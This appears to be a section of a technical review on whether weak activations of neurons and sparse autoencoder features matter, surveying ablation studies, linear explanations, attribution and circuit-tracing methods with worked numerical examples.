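To score a description, the PRISM researchers generated texts that fit it and measured how often they activated the neuron more strongly than unrelated texts did. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions averaged 0.85, where 0.5 is chance, and all five together averaged 0.65. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions among neurons, these averages fell to 0.65 and 0.52, so having five attempts explains some, but not all, of the best description's score. This type of score has the opposite weakness to balanced accuracy, because it often doesn't reveal that a description is too narrow. In Oikarinen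 and colleagues' test, it fell in only 53 per cent of cases after they removed half the labels.

PRISM covers more of a feature's range when the feature is active less often. For a neuron active in most excerpts, the top 1 per cent leaves out nearly all of its activations. An SAE feature active in fewer than 1 per cent of excerpts would have all of those excerpts in the sample, including the weak ones. But PRISM bases each description on the strongest excerpts in a group, so a weak concept would get its own description only if its excerpts formed a separate group.

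### Human judgement across the range

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had people check explanations against examples from the whole activation range. Their system displays 20 examples for each feature, five from each quarter of its range, along with explanations from three language models and the scores for those explanations. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours using it to judge features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. They labeled a feature "well explained" if its explanations matched the pattern across all the examples, and "noisy" if the examples had no coherent pattern. Other categories covered explanations that missed a pattern and pairs of features that split one concept arbitrarily.

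A classifier then extended each person's judgements to all 16,384 features, labelling 45 to 51 per cent of them well explained and 43 to 46 per cent noisy. If these figures are right, a careful reader can't find a pattern across the activation range for nearly half the features, and writing better explanations would not fix this.

The figures are uncertain because each person assigned a final category to only 85 to 106 features, and the classifier was not very accurate. Kim and colleagues compared the labels with a reference set that one of them made with help from Claude Opus 4.8. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the human labels scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set contained many difficult cases, which probably lowered the classifier's scores.

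When Kim and colleagues sorted the features using only automatic scores, they correctly identified 10 per cent of the noisy features in the reference set and mislabelled 58 per cent as well explained. Using labels based on human judgement, they identified 67 to 87 per cent of the noisy features, but also rejected many that the reference set counted as well explained. People were therefore stricter in general, not just more accurate.

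"Noisy" features may have a clear function. Paulo and colleagues found a feature with a detection score of only 0.6 that makes the model produce words about reputation. Its effect on the output is easy to describe, even though the texts that activate it are hard to summarise. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features like this may need their own category.

### Low activations as a contrast

Weakly activating inputs can also help people work out what a feature's strong activations mean. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) tested this on SAE features from two image models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They gave GPT-5.6-Terra evidence about a feature, then showed it two similar new images and asked it to predict which would activate the feature more strongly. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for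 DINOv3 on collections of bird, car and general images.

| Evidence about the feature | Birds (NABirds) | Birds (CUB) | Cars | General (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description of top images | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top and low-activation images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| Top and low-activation images, plus reconstructions | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

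The top images were more useful than a description the same model wrote from them, so putting the pattern into words lost information. Adding low-activation images helped in all eight combinations of model and image collection, by 1.7 to 6.9 points. Gu and colleagues use these images to show what images without the feature look like, and the benefit may come from that contrast, so the improvement does not show that low activations have a meaning of their own.

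Comparing top and low-activation images may not separate two properties that usually occur together. For one bird feature, the comparison suggested pale tail feathers, but the feature might also have been responding to the tail's position or prominence, or to whether the bird was flying. Gu and colleagues changed the feature's activation inside the model and turned the result back into an image. Increasing the activation made the tail whiter, which suggested that the feature responds to colour.

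Adding these reconstructions to the top and low-activation images improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, and reduced it by 0.7 points for DINOv3 on ImageNet. The low-activation images therefore improved predictions more than the reconstructions did. Reconstructions can answer a question that low-activation images do not, as in the bird example, but the accuracy figures do not measure how often this happens.

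## How much low activations affect the model's output

An explanation's failure to predict low activations would hardly matter if those activations had almost no effect on the model's output. Anthropic's researchers lean towards thinking low activations do have this little effect, and they regard the largest activations as the most important. Researchers can test this by ablation, which means setting an activation to zero, running the rest of the model and measuring how much the output changes. The most detailed ablation results are for neurons in image models, and the evidence for SAE features is more scattered.

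### The effect of the top images

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) studied ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Each channel in the network applies one detector across the whole image. Oikarinen and Weng treated each channel as a neuron and averaged its activation over the image to get a single number. They ablated the neurons one at a time and recorded how the network's answers changed on 50,000 images.

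For neuron k and an image x with correct label y, they define the neuron's impact as

I_k(x, y) = (ΔAcc − ΔL) ÷ 2

ΔAcc is 1 if the network is right with the neuron and wrong without it, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise, divided by the number of images that the intact network gets right. ΔL is the loss with the neuron minus the loss without it, divided by the network's total loss. A positive impact means that the neuron helps on that image. *Top Impact* is the share of a neuron's total effect that comes from the fraction β of images that activate it most:

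TI_k(β) = Σ |I_k| over the top β of images ÷ Σ |I_k| over all images

The top 10 per cent of images account for 31.42 per cent of the effect on average, compared with 10 per cent if every image mattered equally. The top half account for 77.46 per cent. The top 15 images, the number MILAN relies on, account for only 0.258 per cent. The top 100, the number CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method by the same two researchers, uses for its labels, account for 1.522 per cent.

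The top 15 images are only 0.03 per cent of the 50,000, so these figures are less damaging to explanations built from top examples than they look. A top-15 image has about 8.6 times the average effect (0.258 divided by 0.03). The table gives this ratio for each band of images.

| Images, ranked by activation | Share of images | Share of effect | Effect per image (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% | 8.6 |
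| 16th to 100th | 0.17% | 1.26% | 7.4 |
| Rest of the top 2% | 1.8% | 8.7% | 4.8 |
| Rest of the top 10% | 8% | 21.2% | 2.7 |
| Rest of the top half | 40% | 46.0% | 1.2 |
| Bottom half | 50% | 22.5% | 0.45 |

A strongly activating image matters much more than a weakly activating one, as Anthropic's researchers expect. But weakly activating images are so numerous that more than two thirds of the effect comes from outside the top tenth. The masking test by La Rosa and colleagues, on another image network, supports the same conclusion.

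The effect is more concentrated in later layers. The top tenth of images accounts for 12.4 per cent of the effect in the first layer, barely more than an equal share, and 39.4 per cent in the last block of layers.

The last block also allows a rough check on whether effect is proportional to activation. Two randomly selected neurons in that block had activations between 5.3 and 8.5 on their top five images and between 1.2 and 2.7 on images ranked between the top 1 and 10 per cent, a drop to about a third or a quarter. The block's average effect per image also fell to about a third, from 10.6 for the top 15 images to 3.2 for those between the top 2 and 10 per cent. This gives some support to weighting by activation, though two neurons are too few to settle the matter.

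### Linear explanations

Since most of a neuron's effect comes from outside its top images, Oikarinen and Weng propose describing the whole range with one formula. A *linear explanation* predicts a neuron's activation on an image as a weighted sum:

s(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ P(cᵢ | x)

Here P(cᵢ | x) is the probability that concept cᵢ is present in the image. It comes from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase fits an image. To find the weights, Oikarinen and Weng first fit a linear model with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero. A search then adds one concept at a time and stops at ten concepts, or when another concept would raise the correlation with the real activations by 0.02 or less. Explanations for the last block of ResNet-50 average between four and five concepts.

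One of the randomly selected neurons has the explanation

2.12 × lemur + 1.19 × beverage + 0.36 × mammal + 0.44

For a clear photograph of a lemur, which is also a mammal, the formula predicts 2.12 + 0.36 + 0.44 = 2.92. It predicts 1.63 for a drink, 0.80 for some other mammal and 0.44 for an image with none of these. A label based on the top images would probably mention lemurs and leave out drinks.

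Neuron 136 is the best example of a neuron whose meaning changes across its activation range. Its formula starts with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. Oikarinen and Weng divided its range into eight equal intervals and plotted the image categories in each. Snow and skiing dominate the high intervals, and dog-like animals dominate the lower ones. They describe these as two distinct roles, and the existing methods found only the snow role. Sled dogs connect the two subjects, so the roles may be less separate than they seem. Neuron 140 responds to birds throughout its range, with different kinds of bird at different activation strengths.

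This description is simpler than La Rosa and colleagues' five ranges with three concepts each. To test its accuracy, Oikarinen and Weng had a second SigLIP model predict activations on 10,000 new images from the explanations alone. They scored the predictions by correlation and by a form of ablation, in which they replaced the neuron's real activation with the predicted one and measured how much the loss changed. An ablation score of 1 means the loss didn't change, and 0 means it changed as much as it does when every activation is replaced with the neuron's average. The table gives averages for the last block.

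| Explanation | Correlation | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Linear, from labels | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| Linear, from SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.073 |

The linear explanations are clearly better, but even the best leave more than nine tenths of the neuron's effect unexplained. A correlation of 0.38 reduces prediction error only slightly. Predictions with correlation r have errors √(1 − r²) times as large as those from always predicting the average, and for r = 0.377 that factor is 0.926. If the disturbance to the loss is proportional to the error, the ablation score should be about 1 − 0.926 = 0.074, very close to the measured 0.073.

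Some of the advantage comes from using related models to write and test the explanations. With a different test model, the correlation for the SigLIP version fell from 0.38 to 0.30, which was still the best. A formula with four or five terms can also fit more than a single phrase can. The scores do not show how much of the improvement comes from low activations, and correlation gives low activations little weight. Oikarinen and Weng think better explanations would help, but that much of the difficulty comes from many neurons having no simple explanation.

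### What Top Impact counts

Top Impact adds up absolute effects, so it counts an image on which the neuron does harm as much as one on which it helps. This makes small activations look more important than a net measure would. Suppose a network is right to be undecided between two answers, each of which is correct half the time, and ablating a neuron shifts the log-odds towards the first answer:

| Shift in log-odds | Change in loss if the first answer is correct | If the second is correct | Average absolute change | Average net change |
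|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.049 | +0.051 | 0.050 | 0.00125 |
| 1.0 | −0.380 | +0.620 | 0.500 | 0.120 |

Making the shift ten times larger multiplies its absolute effect by ten but its net harm by almost a hundred. Small shifts help about as often as they hurt, and their effects nearly cancel. Top Impact therefore measures how much a neuron changes individual answers, which is different from how much worse the network would perform without it.

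A crude correction is to square the effect per image in each band of the earlier table. The top tenth of images then accounts for about 63 per cent of the total instead of 31. The top 15 images still account for only 1.3 per cent, so the argument against relying on them alone still holds. The bottom half accounts for about 6 per cent, which leaves only a weak argument for considering it.

The accuracy part of the measure is zero unless ablation changes whether the answer is right, which happens most easily when the network's top answers have nearly equal scores. A weak activation on a borderline image can therefore count for more than a strong one on an easy image. Averaging the activation over the image can also keep a small object that strongly activates one spot out of the top 15.

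Zero may also be an unnatural value for these neurons. The lemur formula has a constant of 0.44, which is the activation it predicts when none of its concepts is present, and many of the other formulas have constants near 0.4. Setting such a neuron to zero puts it below its usual baseline on nearly every image, which may change the network's output even if the activation carried no information.

The choice of replacement value can greatly change the result of ablation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5.5 on 1 per cent of images and 0.45 on the rest, for an average of 0.5, and that the effect of ablation is proportional to the change in activation. If researchers replace the activation with zero, the top 1 per cent of images accounts for 11 per cent of the effect. If they replace it with the average, the strong activations change by 5 and the others by 0.05, so the top 1 per cent accounts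 for 50 per cent. Oikarinen and Weng use the average as the reference point in their ablation scores, while Top Impact uses zero.

*Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* reports a small amateur experiment on which attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, drives a particular SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B. Setting one head's output to zero cut the feature's activation by 57 per cent, but replacing the output with its average raised the activation by 7 per cent. The disagreement appeared with three separately trained SAEs, although the percentages come from one run.

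This objection is weaker for SAE features, because their normal value is zero. For the same reason, the ResNet-50 figures do not apply to them. An image channel responds at least slightly to most images, whereas an SAE feature may fire on one token in a thousand. Ablating it on the other 999 has no effect, so the top 0.1 per cent of tokens would account for all of its impact by definition. A fair version of Top Impact for SAEs would rank only the tokens on which the feature fires.

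Ablating an individual channel of a language model also affects the scores of possible next tokens more broadly than ablating an SAE feature does. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites a measure of this spread from OpenAI, which squares the sum of the absolute changes in the scores and divides the result by the sum of the squared changes. If ablation changes m scores equally and leaves the rest alone, the measure equals m. As a share of all the scores, it is 10 to 14 per cent for SAE features and about 60 per cent for channels. Summing absolute changes adds up the diffuse effects of ablating a channel.

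### Active features and influential features

Researchers can also test whether the features most active on a prompt have the most effect on a language model's output. Templeton and colleagues did this with an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They ablated each active feature in turn and measured how much Claude 3 Sonnet's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" changed.

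The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are plausible steps towards the answer. But the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation across the prompt, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd.

A different ranking, by *attribution*, did much better. Eight of its top ten features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active. Attribution estimates the effect of turning a feature off without running the model again:

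attributionᵢ = fᵢ × (**g** · **d**ᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the feature's activation, **d**ᵢ is its direction, and **g** is the gradient, which measures how much the preference for "Sacramento" would change if the model's activity moved slightly in each direction. Attribution depends on both the activation and how much the feature's direction affects the answer, so a weakly active feature can have a larger attribution than a strongly active one. For example, an activation of 10 and an effect of 0.01 give an attribution of 0.1, while an activation of 1 and an effect of 0.5 give 0.5.

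Across this prompt and another about a man who wants to be alone, attribution correlated with ablation effects at about 0.81 and activation at about 0.12. In the second prompt, the features with the largest effects were for a need to be alone and for sadness. The most active features, apart from those for the start of the text, included two that fired on the words "be" and "alone", an example of how strong activation often just reflects which words are in the prompt.

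A feature's effect also depends on the question. When Templeton and colleagues asked instead about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Kobe Bryant and Lakers features again had large effects, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. A fixed activation threshold could separate those two cases only if the features' activations also differed greatly between the prompts.

This is good evidence against using activation to decide which features to examine in a prompt, but weaker evidence about low activations as defined here. The California feature ranked 97th by activation among the features, but it might have been near its own maximum, where its name fits. Templeton and colleagues also call the example somewhat cherry-picked. The influential features were less revealing with other comparison words or on other prompts.

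Language models contain a few extremely large values, called massive activations, that can dominate measurements, including rankings of features by ablation effect. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranked the SAE features of nine models this way and averaged the effects of the top 50. Excluding a small group of features, between 0.7 and 3.9 per cent, lowered that average in every model. It fell by 87 per cent in GPT-2, from 0.0966 to 0.0130 nats (the unit of loss), but by only 16 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. A list of the most influential features may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary concepts, and a study that found large activations to be the most important would need to check that a few features like those excluded do not account for the result.

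Even a feature's strongest activation may have little effect on the model's output. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined features in an image model that identifies aircraft. Suppressing a feature only at the spot in the image where it was most active lowered the correct aircraft's score by an average of 0.007. Suppressing it over the whole image had a larger effect for one feature, but did not change the predicted aircraft for any of the top 50 images of any feature tested. Either the classifier hardly used these features or other features carried the same information. Since suppressing a feature can have little effect even at high activation, a small effect at low activation would be more informative if the same feature had a large effect at high activation.

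### Turning off the code error feature

If a feature's weak activations serve other purposes, turning the feature off should affect more than the task it is named for. The co-author who commented on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that if the code error feature represents code errors only at its highest activations, turning it off should also make the model worse at whatever tasks use the lower ones.

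Anthropic's experiment with this feature, which the co-author calls an ablation, does not test the prediction, because Templeton and colleagues set the feature far below zero rather than to zero. At every token, they split the model's activity into the SAE's reconstruction and a remainder, changed one feature in the reconstruction, left the remainder alone, and ran the later layers on the result.

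Suppose the feature's maximum is 10 and its activation on some token is 0.5. Ablation would lower that activation by 0.5. Setting it to minus five times the maximum lowers it by 50.5, and by 50 on a token where the feature was inactive. With one prompt, the model overlooked the bug and even rewrote the code without it. But nearly all of the change in activation came from pushing the feature below zero, so we can't tell from this result what the activation of 0.5 was doing. Testing the co-author's prediction would require setting the feature to zero on ordinary text and measuring the model's performance on other tasks.

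Later work on similar features did check whether steering causes damage. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found SAE features that predict errors in a model's code fairly well, with a combined score for precision and recall of 0.82. Steering with SAE features corrected 4.04 per cent of the wrong programs but broke 14.66 per cent of the correct ones. At those rates, steering every program would fix more than it broke only if more than about 78 per cent of them were wrong. The broken programs are consistent with the co-author's worry, but steering changes activations artificially, so it could break programs even if low activations had no function.

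### SAEs that remove weak activations

Another way to find out whether weak activations matter is to build SAEs without them. The ordinary sparsity penalty already removes some. Consider a single feature with a direction of length 1 and a true strength of a. The SAE chooses the activation f that minimizes

(a − f)² + λf

The minimum is at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a true strength of 0.4 becomes 0 and a true strength of 5 becomes 4.5. The penalty removes the weakest activations but makes the rest too small, a side effect called shrinkage. Templeton and colleagues believe that shrinkage significantly harms their SAEs.

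Two newer designs avoid it. A TopK SAE has no penalty. It calculates all the activations for a token, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives 32, 64 and 128 as typical values of k. A JumpReLU SAE gives each feature its own threshold θ:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

With a threshold of 3, a feature cannot have an activation between 0 and 3. Inputs of 9 and 3.1 keep their values, whereas a bias of −3 would reduce them to 6 and 0.1.

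TopK removes activations that are weak compared with others on the same token, regardless of how they compare with the feature's own maximum. Suppose k is 3. On a token with activations of 9, 7, 6 and 3, the SAE removes the 3. On a token with activations of 4, 3, 1 and 0.5, it keeps the 3 and even the 1. A feature's weak activations can therefore remain in text where few features are strong and be removed where many are.

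OpenAI reported in 2024 that TopK SAEs reconstruct a model's activity more accurately than ReLU SAEs with the same number of active features, and Google DeepMind reported the same for JumpReLU SAEs. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activity well without many weak activations. But during training, the remaining features can learn to represent what the missing activations would have represented, and they may mix concepts as a result, as in the experiments with too few active features. Deleting the weak activations of an SAE that has already been trained could therefore still lose information.

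Researchers sometimes leave out low activations when they interpret features. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a method for finding the kinds of text on which one language model does better than another, describes each feature using the words that activate it most, up to 50 of them. It leaves out any of these words whose activation is both in the lowest quarter of the group and no more than 25 per cent of the highest activation.

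*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) recommends a minimum threshold for evaluating features, on the grounds that a small activation probably means the feature has detected nothing. The paper argues that stronger activations go with higher similarity between the token's vector and the feature's encoder direction. That is true, but a concept that is present can also have low similarity if it makes up only a small part of the token's vector. For example, if a vector of length 50 contains a concept at strength 2, the cosine similarity is 2/50, or 0.04. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, that is about two and a half times the typical similarity between random directions.

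### Reconstruction and output

Anthropic's observation that rounding weak activations to zero barely affects reconstruction is open to a similar doubt, because an SAE's reconstruction can be accurate and still leave out something the model needs. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* studied what SAEs fail to reconstruct in Gemma 2 2B, using a task where the verb has to agree with a subject that a relative clause separates from it. Removing the unreconstructed part from the circuit for this task destroyed the model's performance, and restoring a small group of SAE features in the later middle layers brought it back. The researchers suggest that the unreconstructed part may contain intermediate steps towards those later features.

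The unreconstructed part is not made up of weak activations, so this is only an analogy. But if a researcher rounds a weak activation to zero, its contribution moves from the reconstruction to the unreconstructed part. The model's output may change if the researcher leaves that part out, but it stays exactly the same if the researcher adds the part back before running the later layers, because the sum is unchanged. Hiding weak activations in a display also leaves the model's computation unchanged.

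The same co-author comments that removing smaller activations also increases the model's prediction loss, though less than removing larger ones. The comment includes no figures, but it implies that even a weighted measure should not ignore small activations.

### Removing many weak activations together

Weak activations that each do little can have a large combined effect, because a token can have hundreds of them. Suppose 300 features are active, 290 of them weakly, and each weak one shifts the score of the correct next token by 0.02. If the shifts all go in the same direction, removing the weak activations changes the score by 5.8, enough to reverse almost any prediction. If the directions are random, the shifts mostly cancel, and the typical change is √290 × 0.02, or about 0.34. Ablating the features one at a time gives a change of 0.02 per feature in both cases, so it cannot distinguish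 them.

One commenter on an online forum rebuilt the model's activity at a token from only its k most active SAE features, then watched an attention head in the next step of the computation. In the original text, the head attended to the name "Mary" and not to "John". The top three features were enough to reproduce this. When the commenter replaced "John" with "Martha", the head needed more features to pick out "Mary".

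Mary and Martha are both women's names that begin with the same letters, so the strongest features probably do less to tell them apart. The commenter tentatively concluded that weakly active features matter in cases that depend on nuance. The test was very small, and although the additional features ranked lower for that token, their activations may not have been low for those features. Still, the test suggests how weak activations could be unimportant on most text but essential on some.

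In his comment on Burget's post, Joseph Bloom leaves open whether low activations contribute so little to the reconstruction that they are harmless in practice, or whether the true number of active features is very high. The thorough study he suggested would have to remove only the activations below a chosen share of each feature's maximum and leave the unreconstructed part alone. It would then have to compare the loss with the loss from removing the same total amount of strong activation. The preliminary SAE test by Haider and colleagues came close to this, but it used each topic's activation range, which could be anywhere on the scale. The study would also have to report results for individual prompts, because a low average loss could hide cases where the model confuses Mary with Martha.

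## What circuits show about low activations

Ablation measures how much a weak activation matters, but not what it represents. Circuit analysis can help identify what it represents because it describes a feature by the tokens and earlier features that drive it and the later features and outputs it drives. Researchers can trace these connections at any activation strength, so they do not have to start from the highest-activating examples.

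### Adding up a feature's inputs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a method for doing this on a single prompt. It uses transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but use a sum of features to reproduce what a layer of neurons computes from its input. The features then stand in for the neurons. If researchers also hold fixed where the attention heads look and how the model rescales its vectors, the direct effect of one feature on another is a multiplication:

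Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of the upstream feature s, and wₛₜ is the weight of its connection to the later feature t. The weight measures how far the direction that s writes matches the direction that t reads, added up over all the direct routes between them. The product Aₛₜ is the *edge* from s to t. The total input to t is the sum of its edges and its bias:

hₜ = bₜ + Σₛ Aₛₜ

The sum includes edges from the prompt's tokens and from error terms, which represent what the transcoder fails to reproduce. Ameisen and colleagues' encoder formula has no bias, so bₜ is zero there, and a feature fires only if its input exceeds a threshold.

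Feature 3453, the invented combination of the Golden Gate Bridge and positive sentiment, shows what the sum adds to the activation alone. It has an activation of 2 on both of these tokens:

| | Token in a cheerful restaurant review | Token in a neutral sentence about Alcatraz |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge feature's activation | 0 | 0.2 |
| Sentiment feature's activation | 1 | 0 |
| Edge from the bridge feature (weight 10) | 0 | 2 |
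| Edge from the sentiment feature (weight 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Activation of Feature 3453 | 2 | 2 |

A histogram would put both tokens in the same bar, but the edges show that Feature 3453 activates on them for different reasons. Researchers can test this by turning off the sentiment feature, which should stop Feature 3453 from activating on the first token and leave its activation on the second unchanged.

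Edges can also be negative. If the bridge feature contributed 10 and another feature contributed −8, the activation would again be 2, even though the bridge is fully present. A weak activation can therefore be what remains of a strong response after another feature suppresses it, and nobody could tell this from the activation's size.

### Features on a grid of additions

Ameisen and colleagues studied features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add numbers. They gave the model all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activation on the equals sign. For these problems, the plot shows every case where the feature fires, and how strongly. A feature that depends on the sum appears as diagonal stripes, and one that depends on the final digits appears as a regular grid of points.

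The model adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, activating features for sums around 92. Another works out the final digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they produce 95. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the final digit. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, though the same reasoning predicts 92, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

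Before making the plots, the researchers had labelled some of these features from examples in ordinary text, and they made many mistakes. For example, they thought the "6 plus 9" feature was for sums ending in 5, because a 5 often followed it. On the grid, 1,000 pairs have a sum ending in 5, but only 200 combine a final 6 with a final 9 in either order. The wrong label therefore predicts activations on 800 pairs where the feature should not fire.

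The way inputs add up also limits which features are possible. Suppose a feature receives one contribution from each number and fires with an activation of 6 on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Ignoring any bias, the four contributions add up to 12. The additions 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so the activation on at least one of them must be 6 or more. A feature for "the sum is 5" built in one step would therefore fire at least as strongly on a wrong sum. The model needs intermediate features like "6 plus 9" to avoid this. An analysis of connections can predict such errors without any examples.

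The "6 plus 9" feature also fires outside the one domain that a grid covers. Anthropic's researchers found it active in reference lists, for instance on a 1995 article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model seems to get the year by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. A grader given the label "adds 6 and 9" would probably rate the reference list irrelevant and count the activation against the label, even though the feature is doing what the label describes. Some of the zeros that Opus gave to weak activations of other features could have a similar cause, but nobody has traced them.

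Most concepts have no equivalent of the grid. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if they mislabelled features for arithmetic, the many gradations of features for refusing a request must be much harder to tell apart.

Connections can still be informative in such cases. For a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, the researchers grouped the features that carry information about him. One of these features responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". If it were labeled "synergy" from its top examples, its presence here might look like noise. They kept it because it also responds to the name and shares a role with the rest of the group. Turning off the whole group had a large effect on the answer "basketball", but this doesn't show how much the synergy feature contributed.

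### Reading a feature from its weights

The weights are the same whether a feature fires strongly or weakly, so an explanation based on weights does not depend on which activating texts researchers select. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, turned this into an automatic method called WeightLens, which works on transcoders in three steps:

1. Compare the direction that the feature reads with the vector of every token in the vocabulary, and keep the tokens that match unusually well.
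2. Find earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one, and add the tokens from their descriptions.
3. Run each of these tokens through the model, and keep only those that activate the feature.

The method found at least one valid token for 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B. The remaining features mostly depend on context, so no single token reliably activates them. Descriptions from top examples were also poor for these features.

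On about 250 features per layer, WeightLens descriptions did at least as well as descriptions from top examples at helping a language model write texts that activate the feature. They did worse on *purity*, a measure close to specificity that tests whether the feature fires mainly on texts that fit the description. WeightLens finds tokens that will activate a feature but leaves more of its other activations unexplained. Labels usually fail on those other activations, so WeightLens does not solve the problem at low activation.

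In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) applied a similar idea to SAE features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, looking mainly at each feature's output. For each feature, they found the ten tokens whose scores it raises most, then tested whether those tokens have similar spellings, whether they have similar vectors, and whether the feature's effect is concentrated on a few tokens. On average across layers, 24 per cent of features in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 26 per cent in the 9-billion-parameter one passed all three tests.

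These percentages depend on the cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer about two thirds of the way through the model, so half the features in that layer fail each test by construction. The tests also detect only features tied to particular words. Liu and Deng argue that many other features have a computational role, such as changing where the next layer's attention heads attend, and that descriptions of activating texts miss this role.

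They checked the predictions by ablation. When they removed a feature that had passed, the score of its main token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for similar features that had failed. But they ran each test on the prompt that activates the feature most, so the results do not measure the effect of a weak activation.

### Weights that the model never uses

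A strong connection between two features has no effect if the first is never active when it could influence the second. Millions of features share the same space, so many connections are only interference between directions that happen to overlap. Ameisen and colleagues examined the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion linked features that never fired together. Some of these pairs might fire together in a larger sample, but many of the weights are probably interference.

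Researchers can filter out such connections by also considering how the two features behave on real text. One measure, the expected attribution, is the average contribution from s to t over all tokens, counting only those where t fires:

ERA = wₛₜ × average of aₛ where t is active, and 0 elsewhere

Ameisen and colleagues prefer a second measure, which gives more weight to tokens where t is strongly active:

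TWERA = wₛₜ × average(aₛ aₜ) ÷ average(aₜ)

Their reason is that small activations often mix several meanings. This makes the connections easier to interpret, but partly by giving less weight to low activations. Feature 3453 shows the effect. The table uses the original 100,000 tokens, of which 10,000 are positive, and a second version with only 1,000 positive tokens.

| Measure | Bridge, original text | Sentiment, original text | Bridge, fewer positive tokens | Sentiment, fewer positive tokens |
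|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| ERA | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| TWERA | 0.49 | 1.91 | 3.4 | 1.4 |

In the original text, both measures rank sentiment first, but TWERA reduces sentiment's lead from a factor of 20 to about 4. In the second version, 990 of the feature's 1,090 activations still come from sentiment alone, yet TWERA ranks the bridge first. Someone who read only the top of the list would again name the feature after the bridge.

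Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in TWERA. It depends heavily on how often features fire together, so some connections with tiny weights rank highly. It also handles suppression badly. If one feature always prevents another from firing, the two are never active together, so their connection scores zero.

### Grouping activations by their causes

Golimblevskaia and colleagues also developed CircuitLens, which traces many activations of one feature and sorts them by cause. For each text that activates the feature, the method lists the earlier features and attention heads that contributed most. It then groups texts whose lists overlap, and a language model describes each group separately.

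The method selects texts from the whole activation range. It records the feature's highest activation in each text, sorts these values into 20 bins and draws 100 texts, weighting each text by 1/n^0.9, where n is the number of texts in its bin. A bin of 10,000 texts then has only about twice the total weight of a bin of 10, so the sample includes weak activations without being dominated by them. The method does not separately sample weak activations in texts that also contain a strong one.

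Features in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B averaged 1.05 groups, while those in layers 7, 12 and 21 averaged 4.5, 2.8 and 2.95. So in the later layers, texts that activate the same feature often do so through different routes. The method sometimes splits one mechanism into parts, so a feature with several groups may still have only one meaning. One feature in layer 12 seemed to fire on unrelated things until the researchers hid all the words except those that had contributed through attention. The remaining words, such as "the", "this", "former" and "latter", showed that the feature responds to things the text has already mentioned.

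CircuitLens would separate Feature 3453's restaurant review from the sentence about Alcatraz, because their lists of causes do not overlap. But it would probably group the Alcatraz sentence with real mentions of the bridge, because both lists contain the bridge feature. The lists record only which features contributed, not how strongly, so a bridge feature at 0.2 would look the same as one at 1.

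The published scores do not show how much it helps to sample the whole activation range. CircuitLens did best with top examples from 2.3 billion tokens, but the researchers sampled the whole range from only 24 million tokens, so the larger body of text may explain the difference. Descriptions based on the smaller body of text still beat standard descriptions from top examples in some cases.

### What a feature drives

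Two features can have nearly identical top examples but different effects. A preliminary test in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) began with two features that both fire on the word "green" when someone asks the model for the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "green" to "red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature's connections lead mainly to features for colour codes in web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

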